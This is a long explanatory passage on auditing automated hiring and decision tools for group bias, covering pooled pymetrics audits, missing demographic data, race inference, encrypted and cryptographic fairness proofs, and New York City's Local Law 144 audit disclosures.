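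The 2026 study's project page gives a different explanation, which is that earlier studies found little adverse impact because they examined the vendor's data as a whole. It links to the 2021 audit as an example. That description fits pymetrics' own published analysis but not the 2021 audit. Wilson and colleagues studied code and the data for one model, and did not pool results from different jobs.

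The 2026 results do conflict with the broader impression that pymetrics' process kept its deployed models within the four-fifths rule. They also raise doubts about the company's checks on deployed models, which Wilson and colleagues had not audited. pymetrics may have found and replaced some of the failing models, whose earlier recommendations would still be in the data, but the study doesn't report whether the company did so.

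Another audit shows how a pooled test can keep producing a pass. In June 2023 the auditing firm BABL AI published its *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, prepared for New York City's law on hiring software. pymetrics had run the tests itself on pooled data from 2022, the last year that the 2026 study covers. The impact ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall verdict was "PASS".

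BABL AI's figures also appear to contain a mistake. The table for race and sex combined includes 237,416 men, but the table for sex alone includes 197,821. Someone probably swapped the labels for men and women in one of them. Readers can spot the mismatch only because the report gives the number of people in each group.

Buyers may not notice how narrow an audit was. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that Frida Polli, a founder of pymetrics, cited the Northeastern audit as a check that the company's tests had no disparate impact by race or sex. An employer could easily assume that this check covered its own applicants, but it did not. Bana told Smith that people who read that a product has been audited tend to take the claim at face value.

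Harver did not respond when *Fortune* asked about the 2026 study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the company does not seem to have replied publicly since. In a useful reply, Harver would say when it checked the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, what it found and which models it replaced.

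## Testing for group differences when demographic data is missing

An auditor cannot calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who belongs to the group, and many organisations do not have this information. Sometimes the law prevents them from asking. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also generally bars them from collecting applicants' race, except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, 2026). Many technology companies have never asked, and others ask but get few answers. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey, and most of pymetrics' race data was missing too.

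### How a pass becomes an unknown

Suppose a hiring tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 per cent of the most selected group. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But another 50 applicants did not state their race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, give a formula for how much those people could change the result, where x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown:

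selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

At the lower limit, all 50 unknown applicants are Black and the tool rejected them all. The selection rate for Black applicants is 45/150, or 30 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.60. At the upper limit, all 50 are Black and the tool selected them all, so the rate is 95/150, or 63 per cent, and the ratio is 1.27. Black applicants would then have the highest selection rate, and the group that previously had the highest rate would have an impact ratio of 0.79. The same data are therefore compatible with adverse impact against either group or neither. The reported pass would have held at both limits with 12 unknown applicants, but not with 13.

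Gerchick and colleagues advise auditors to publish these bounds along with the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which might narrow the range. If the tool selected 24 of the 50 unknown applicants, the range shrinks to between 0.71 and 1.11. However, this calculation keeps the comparison group's rate at 50 per cent, although some of the unknown applicants may belong to that group. If the comparison group also had 100 known applicants and its rate could change, the range would be 0.59 to 1.41 without the unknown applicants' selection rate and 0.60 to 1.40 with it. The bounds also don't account for chance, so they need a confidence interval.

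### The bounds applied to New York City's audits

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them and found that 83 per cent lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data outnumbered the rest. Where an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, the researchers calculated bounds on the impact ratios and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

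That figure allows for the most extreme case, in which every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question and the tool rejected them all. It is a poor estimate of what happened, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. Very small groups also push the figure up. If a tool selected two of four Native Hawaiian applicants and 50 others are unknown, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.93.

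The share falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. This is a much stronger assumption, and the researchers' literature review suggested that it seldom holds. For example, people who fear discrimination may be less willing to state their race. The calculation still allows for the possibility that the tool rejected every unknown member of a group. In the example above, if half of the known applicants were Black, 25 of the unknown applicants would be assumed to be Black too, and the ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.12.

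The two percentages show how often a reader cannot rely on a reported pass, not how many tools discriminate. Both include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

### Asking people directly

One way to fill the gap is to ask more people for their demographic data. Self-reports are usually the best evidence of how someone identifies, but people who answer may differ from those who don't, as LinkedIn found with its own respondents. Its researchers tried a statistical correction, which showed which group was worse off but not reliably by how much. They would also have had to recalibrate it for every system they tested, so they abandoned it.

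### Inferring race from names and addresses

Another remedy is to estimate each person's race. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of that product over all races

For example, 40 per cent of people with a certain surname might be Black and 60 per cent white, and a certain postcode might contain 0.05 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.01 per cent of its white population. For someone with that surname in that postcode, multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 for Black and 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white. The probability that the person is Black is 0.020/(0.020 + 0.006), or 77 per cent. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each race, which is wrong wherever relatives live near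 each other.

Regulators disagree about using such estimates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) forbids them in the city's bias audits. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on them in car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify serious penalties. Xin and colleagues report that draft insurance rules in Colorado and guidance from New York State also allow them.

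Using 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. It gave each voter the most likely racial label, and 81 per cent of the labels were right. But it labelled only 280,480 (65 per cent) of the 433,825 Black voters as Black, and labelled 140,072 (32 per cent) as white. The 73.9 per cent accuracy that the paper reports for Black voters is the share of voters labelled Black who had said they were Black.

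To see how these errors affect a fairness test, the researchers matched each voter with the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postcode. The table shows how much higher each group's average premium was than that of white voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Inferred race | Expected from mislabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.68 |
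| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.71 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $2.52 |

The last column shows what would happen if the labelling errors had no connection with price. White voters had the lowest premiums, so when the software wrongly puts some of them in another group, that group's gap shrinks. But in the real data, using inferred race exaggerated the gap for Black voters by 29 per cent, probably because the software and the premiums both depend on address. When the researchers controlled for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, it still exaggerated this gap by 31 per cent.

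These premiums differ only by postcode, age and sex, so location probably distorts this test more than it would a test of hiring. An auditor still can't assume that inference errors make a gap look smaller, and can't correct for them without knowing how they relate to the outcome.

Even equal results for inferred groups do not guarantee equal results for the real ones. In this invented example, a tool selects half of the people in each inferred group:

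| | Labelled Black | Labelled white | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 35 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| White applicants selected | 15 of 20 | 45 of 80 | 60 of 100 |
| All applicants selected | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 by inferred race and 0.67 by actual race. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses its own counterexamples to prove that parity across inferred groups does not guarantee parity across actual groups.

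An auditor can reduce the errors by using the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single label, so that the person in the earlier example counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one. The results can still be too high or too low, so inferred race is more useful for deciding which systems to investigate than for showing that a system meets a narrow tolerance.

### Intermediaries and encrypted matching

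A company that doesn't want to hold race data can have a trusted intermediary match people's race with the company's results and return only group totals. Airbnb has used an outside organisation in this way to measure gaps in booking acceptance, and Meta has used outside organisations to measure how it delivers ads. An intermediary can reduce the privacy risk, but it still needs a source of race data, and both companies relied on estimates of race. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that access to data held by trusted third parties remains difficult to get.

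LinkedIn uses encryption instead, so that two of its own teams can combine their data without showing it to each other:

1. The responsible AI team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial groups. It uses BISG and the members' self-reports, after randomly changing about 5 per cent of the self-reports to protect the people who gave them.
2. The product team prepares the results to be tested, such as how well the system ranked recommendations for each member.
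3. Each team encrypts its own member IDs and then the other team's. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the same member gets the same code in both lists, and the teams can match records without seeing names.
4. The responsible AI team adds up the encrypted results for each group, weighting each member by the probabilities. The product team decrypts only the final group figures.

Osoba and colleagues checked the calculation on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers, and the encrypted results were correct to within 0.0003. They then reported low bias in two live systems. In the first, which ranks members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members as one group with everyone else and found no sign of unfair ranking in the top six places. In the second, which recommends items, recommendation quality did not differ significantly between the six racial groups.

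This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but weaker evidence that the systems are fair. The confidence intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the race estimates. Members whose race is hard to estimate from their names and addresses count partly towards every group, which makes any measured gap smaller. LinkedIn's test can also miss statistically significant differences, because it reports a difference only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. Combining three groups could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

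The recommendation test also left out members outside the United States and members in some states with stricter privacy laws. Every group's score was below 80 per cent of the score for the full test data, probably because of these exclusions, so the result may not apply to all users.

The encryption also meant that testing the software took at least ten times the resources needed for a comparable system run by one team. The method protects members' privacy, but because both teams work for LinkedIn, outsiders cannot check the result.

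### What an audit should disclose about missing data

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine disclosures, which answer three questions:

- **What did the audit compare?** It should list every method of reducing bias that the auditor considered, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that gave identical predictions.
- **How much does the comparison mean?** It should state how much the results change when the auditor simply reruns the audit, how many group labels were available, and whether some groups were missing more labels than others.
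- **Who bears the cost?** It should report gaps for combinations of groups, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is and how often it changes between reruns.

Tomar used four of the census tasks that Ding and colleagues built to test whether these disclosures are needed. Each simulated audit compared an uncorrected model with four alternatives and recommended one. Hiding between 20 and 100 per cent of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present changed it more often, in 53.8 per cent. Part of that higher figure arose because the reruns also drew different samples of people.

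With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2 per cent of the time. This figure was inflated because two of the corrections produced the same model as no correction when labels were missing. Counting identical models as one reduced it to 43.7 per cent.

The results also support reporting accuracy for the worst-off group. One correction, meant to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. The gap between groups shrank, so the correction would have looked like an improvement in a report that gave only that gap.

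Tomar concludes that missing demographic labels matter less than publishing a rate without the context needed to interpret it. The experiment supports this only for choosing a bias correction, because it hid labels from the corrections but used all of them to measure the results. An employer that doesn't know its applicants' race cannot measure the results, so the bounds are more relevant to it. The disclosures Tomar recommends are still worth making because they require no new demographic data, but nobody has tested whether they help the regulators and buyers who read audits.

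### The privacy objection

Collecting demographic data can harm the people it is meant to protect. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone might identify individuals from group results, or that a company might later use the data to discriminate. The risk grows as the company collects more data and keeps it longer. Categories can also be contentious. The US scheme that LinkedIn used had no category for people of Middle Eastern descent, although the government added one in 2024. In Europe, the relevant divisions may be religion, migration status or Roma descent, and they vary by country.

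The argument for collecting demographic data is that without it, a company can neither find discrimination nor show that there is none. A tool can treat racial groups differently even if the company collects no race data, because the tool can rely on traits that are more common in one group. The privacy objection is strongest against a permanent file of named individuals that recruiters or lenders can open. It is much weaker when people answer voluntarily and a separate body keeps their answers for a limited time and uses them only for testing.

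The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that developers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data, such as data on race or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that artificial or anonymous data would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* adds that organisations using high-risk systems, and those developing or using other AI systems, may do the same where bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination.

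The EU's data protection authorities supported the proposal's aim when they reviewed it in January. But they warned that the proposal must not weaken fundamental rights, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The National Law Review reports that they also asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

Deleting the data protects people but makes the result harder to check. ProPublica's error was discovered three years later because the individual records were still available. If a developer has to delete its records after correcting a bias, an outside auditor needs to run the test before the deletion.

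## Proving a fairness result without revealing the model

To protect trade secrets and personal data, developers often refuse to release their models. An auditor who sends test cases to such a model cannot see what produced the answers. The results are useful only if they come from the system that real applicants face, and a company may have reason to make its system look fairer during an audit than it is in use. For more assurance, auditors can compare the answers with what they already know, hide which queries belong to the audit, or ask for a mathematical proof or a signed statement from secure hardware.

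### Comparing answers with independent knowledge

An auditor who knows the right answers to some test cases can check whether the company's answers are plausible. A bank regulator, for example, might know which of a group of past borrowers repaid their loans. The check has three steps:

1. The auditor collects cases with known outcomes from an independent source and keeps them secret.
2. The auditor sends the cases to the model, then measures the gap between groups and the share of answers that disagree with the known outcomes.
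3. If the gap is small but the answers are wrong more often than a good model's should be, the auditor investigates.

This check can expose implausible answers, but it can't prove that the system in use is fair. It assumes that an honest company's model would be reasonably accurate on the auditor's cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proved that the check gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor will compare the answers with. A public benchmark is therefore unsuitable, although it would make it easier for outsiders to repeat the test. Collecting the cases takes the most work, since the company only has to answer queries.

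The researchers simulated four audits with 100 to 5,000 cases. Two used CelebA, the set of celebrity photos used in the smile detector's model card, and compared men with women. The other two used census data to predict who in Minnesota has a job, and compared white people with everyone else. The auditor's limit on wrong answers was the error rate of the best model the researchers had trained. In the smile detection audit, the largest gap a company could hide fell to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three audits, a company could still hide part of the gap.

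The difference probably comes from how hard each task is. Good models rarely disagree about who is smiling, so false answers stand out. They make many more mistakes about who has a job, and an auditor can't easily tell a false answer from an ordinary mistake. Hiring and lending are more like the employment task, so the check may be weakest where people most need it. The limit was also strict, because an honest company would exceed it if its model were less accurate than the researchers' best.

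### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose an audit in which the company never learns which of its answers count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases that resemble real applicants.
2. The company runs its model on every case, stores the answers and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of them. If it later changes an answer, the fingerprint no longer matches.
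3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a way of looking up a database entry without showing the database's owner which one.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks a few answers against ones obtained independently, for example through the company's public service.

To fetch the third of five answers, the auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends them to the company. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which it can do without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, and only the auditor can read it.

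Retrieval is fast. Fetching one answer took 28 milliseconds from a 128 MiB database and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB one. The company also has to run its model on the whole list, but it doesn't have to change the model.

Godinot and colleagues used three real datasets to calculate how often an auditor would notice that a company had hidden half of its gap. The table shows some results for an auditor with 50 independently known answers, assuming an 80 per cent chance that the company fails to recognise each one as a check.

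| Data and groups | Original gap | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 14.8 points | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit. In all seven comparisons, the paper assumes that the company gives enough false answers to remove the whole gap when queries are hidden, but only enough to remove half of it in the ordinary audit. That difference alone roughly doubles the share of false answers, and with it the chance that any one check exposes the company. Detection is also poor when the gap or one of the groups is small, although a gap as small as 0.8 points may not matter much. If the agreed list doesn't resemble real applicants,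 the result may not apply to them.

Another way to hide an audit is to make its queries look like ordinary use. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which organisations such as hospitals and employers query a language model with their own private records and share only the counts. The method assumes that the audited company can't distinguish these queries from its normal traffic.

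Pooling also helps organisations that have too few records to run a reliable audit alone. In one simulation with 20 auditors, many of the separate estimates got the direction of the gap wrong. Some auditors might send false counts to help the company, so each auditor gives less weight to others whose counts are inconsistent between rounds. In tests on two datasets and two language models, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest.

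### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a statement about its secret model is true without revealing anything else about the model.

The company first uses the model's weights to calculate a short string of characters, called a commitment, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the company can't later switch to different weights that match it.

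Next, the company writes out the fairness test as a long list of equations, which cover running the model on each case, counting the favourable decisions for each group and comparing the rates. The company's software then produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy every equation. Producing the proof usually takes far more computing than running the test itself.

Finally, the auditor's software verifies the proof by checking it at random points. As a simplified example, suppose the company's calculation and the correct one correspond to two polynomials of degree 1,000. If the polynomials differ, they have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. An auditor who picks one of 10¹⁹ points at random therefore has at most a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of missing the difference.

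### What fairness proofs can guarantee so far

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate stating how far their other details could change without changing the decision, whatever their sex or other protected trait. On a German credit dataset, producing a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes, and the proof was only 43.5 kilobytes. But the models were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight units each, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models.

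A personal certificate also doesn't limit the gap between groups, because a tool can ignore applicants' sex and still select far fewer women than men.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address gaps between groups and include decisions about real people. Their system has three phases:

1. The company commits to a model and proves that the gap in selection rates is within an agreed limit on a dataset it has chosen.
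2. For each real applicant, the company signs its decision, and the applicant's software sends the auditor a fingerprint of the application and the decision. This takes about a quarter of a second and reveals neither of them to the auditor.
3. The company proves that the gap across all its recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor then draws a random sample from each group. For every decision in the sample, the company proves that the committed model made it and that the record matches the applicant's fingerprint.

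The third phase prevents a company from relying on an unusually favourable dataset in the first. If the reported gap differs from the true one by ε, and the auditor samples ν decisions from each group, then:

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 decisions from each group, an error of one percentage point would go undetected at most about once in 190 million audits. An error of a quarter of a point would go undetected less than 1 per cent of the time. In one place the paper gives the one-in-190-million figure for a sample of 1,000 per group, but the formula gives about 0.7 per cent for that sample size.

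For logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the final audit took less than 90 minutes on a laptop. For an image-recognition network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per decision for a million decisions, or about 112 days of computing.

OATH assumes that applicants give accurate information, that the company doesn't invent applicants and that nobody colludes. It also requires data on each applicant's group, which many companies don't have. Its standard procedure sets a separate cutoff for each group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex in employment tests. The proof would also work with a single cutoff, provided the model met the fairness limit.

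Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, made proofs much faster by calculating an upper limit on the fairness gap from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, instead of running the model on any cases. They then prove that the calculation is correct. For a network with 47 million parameters, this took 343 seconds on a laptop.

The method gains speed but proves only very loose limits. A gap in selection rates can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, but every upper limit Zhang and colleagues report is above 1. For one network trained on the COMPAS data, the actual gap was 0.249 and the proven limit was 173. They acknowledge this and suggest comparing a model's score with those of public models of the same design, because fairer models tended to score lower. That might help rank similar models, but it can't support a claim that a gap is below five percentage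 points. A buyer who receives a valid proof therefore still needs to check what it proves.

### Whether large language models are within reach

Companies can now prove that a particular large language model produced a particular response. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* that proving a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost about 6.4 cents.

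Such a proof doesn't show that the response is fair, but if the company publishes the responses, anyone can score them. Vladimirova and colleagues' stereotype test, for example, used 3,200 responses. Even if each one needed a full 4,096-token proof, proving them all would take about 82 hours on one chip and cost about $205.

Solberg's proofs don't fully hide the model, and about 20,000 of them would reveal its weights. He therefore recommends them for models whose weights are already public. He also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which does hide the weights and has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, and the system doesn't check random sampling, which rules out many tests of longer answers.

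A multiple-choice answer needs only one token, however, so a company could probably use FlashProve to prove its score on the BBQ bias benchmark. At the speed Solberg reports, all 58,492 questions would take about six days on one chip. Nobody seems to have published such a proof yet. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a version for commercial services, puts the storage requirement at 32 to 64 bytes per parameter, or 13 to 26 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

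Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number calculations, which can change its answers. In Solberg's main test, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. A fairness result for the converted model doesn't automatically apply to the original, so the company would have to give customers the converted version. It would also have to commit to the chatbot's instructions and filters, because a proof about the model alone doesn't cover them.

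### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An auditor could use one to test a secret model without seeing it:

1. The company loads its model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the test.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of each and runs the test.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the result, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
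4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the model's fingerprint with the one that the company published.

The signed statement, or attestation, is evidence that this test gave this result on this model. The model can keep its usual arithmetic and run at close to its normal speed, so this method is probably the most practical of the four for proving the results of long tests on very large models. However, it requires suitable chips and software.

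The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and Godinot and colleagues think this limits regulators' use of the method. The auditor also has to trust that the chip resists tampering, even though it may be in the audited company's building. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both assumptions because its security is based on mathematics.

A signed test result covers only that test. To show that customers get the tested model, the company would also need to run its live service on secure chips and let customers or the auditor check the model's fingerprint with each decision.

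### What no proof settles

A company can validly prove a fairness result that measures the wrong thing. For example, the developer of the health-risk tool that selected patients by predicted cost instead of illness could have proved that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

The choice of groups can mislead in the same way. A valid proof that there is no gap by race or by sex would not rule out a large gap between Black women and Black men.

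The choice of data is also open to dispute. Yadav et al., Franzese et al. and Zhang et al. all tested their systems on the Adult dataset, whose income threshold can make a method look better than it is. Secrecy makes such problems harder to find, because outsiders can't explore the records as Barenstein did with ProPublica's file. A company that keeps its model and data secret should therefore publish the exact statement it has proved, where the data came from, and why it chose that metric, those groups and that limit.

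## What the law requires to be published, and what publication has achieved

Companies that keep their models and data secret seldom volunteer the details outsiders need to judge a fairness result, so some governments require disclosure. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It requires employers to publish audits of the software they use to screen job applicants.

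### What New York City requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees up for promotion. Before using such a tool for a job in the city, an employer must have an independent auditor test it, and then renew the audit every year. The employer is responsible for this even if it rents the tool from a vendor.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median for everyone assessed. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations, but the auditor may leave out any group that makes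 up less than 2 per cent of the data.

The employer must post a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the date the employer started using the tool, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. For each group, it gives the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio.

The law sets no pass mark. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post those figures and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its guidance that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

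The scoring rate can also fail to show a gap at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 130 of them are men, women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

Many tools fall outside the law. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives 40 per cent of the weight to the tool's score, 40 per cent to an interview and 20 per cent to references would apparently need no audit. Moving one percentage point from the interview to the score would bring the tool within the law. Nobody outside the company can see those weights.

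### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits in October and November 2023, as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

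The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by posting no report. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rule, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have put the report somewhere hard to find, or be withholding it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation without knowing whether the law applies. They say that, for the same reason, nobody can establish whether the law has reduced discrimination.

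The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law changed its behaviour but did not necessarily make its hiring fairer.

The replies also revealed two audit reports that the students had missed, so a search like this probably undercounts published reports. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and other employers may behave differently. Even so, few applicants will find a report that trained students can't find in half an hour.

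Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers published were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The researchers suspect that employers with bad results kept them private, though the tools may have been fair. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, without explaining why. Auditors also told members of the team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold.

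Withholding a bad audit result can make financial sense. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could give plaintiffs evidence.

### What auditors said about their work

Those comments from auditors come from *Auditing Work* (2024), for which Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts working with the law. The auditors' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some resisted handing them over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers made it harder to get data.

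Even with the data, an auditor has a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One auditor said that the city says almost nothing about how to make that choice, and that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Under the guidance, auditors should explain any limits on the data they used, but readers have no records to check the explanation against.

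The interviews also suggest that some audits broke the rules. The city forbids auditors from inferring people's race or sex, but interviewees said that the practice continued. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the US population is. If an auditor applied the same assumption to the people the tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1, regardless of whom the tool selected.

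The interviewees also disagreed on who counts as an auditor. The city doesn't license auditors or keep an approved list. Some interviewees helped clients fix the problems they found, while others thought giving advice would compromise their independence. Some employers had used another department of their own company for early audits, although the rule disqualifies anyone who works for the employer.

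The law seems to have had some good effects inside companies. One auditor said that clients who had been "frugal" with their data gave full access once the first results showed a problem. Another said that the audits encouraged staff to discuss how their company used AI. Both accounts come from people who sell audits, and neither shows that applicants fared better. But they do suggest that employers can learn from a compulsory test something they would not otherwise have looked for.

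### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits, to which their bounds for missing demographic data also apply. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

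Three-quarters of the reports used historical data (records of real applicants). Another 16 per cent used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the rest. The city sets no standards for test data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 even if the real tool is badly biased. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

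Historical data can be uninformative too. An auditor may pool records from several employers and types of job, and the pymetrics study showed that pooling can hide large gaps in particular positions. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audit reports for tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules may well permit this, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such a report how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

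Basic facts were often missing. The researchers could not identify the position in 62 per cent of audits or the date of first use in 86 per cent, although the rule requires employers to publish that date. In a few cases they could not find the auditor's name.

More than half of the audits (53 per cent) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386, but most of the difference may arise because they counted individual ratios, while the later study counted audits with at least one low ratio. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so if low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered more audits over a longer period. All of its low ratios came from comparisons involving race, alone or combined with sex.

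Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. In 54 per cent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. Auditors were often confused about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 80 per cent of a tiny group, 50 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.53 if the tiny group is the comparison, but 0.84 if the auditor leaves that group out because it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

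Following a tool over time was even harder. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers and auditors had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a better ratio meant that the tool had improved.

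### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody has confirmed those 17, and several may concern the same company, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases.

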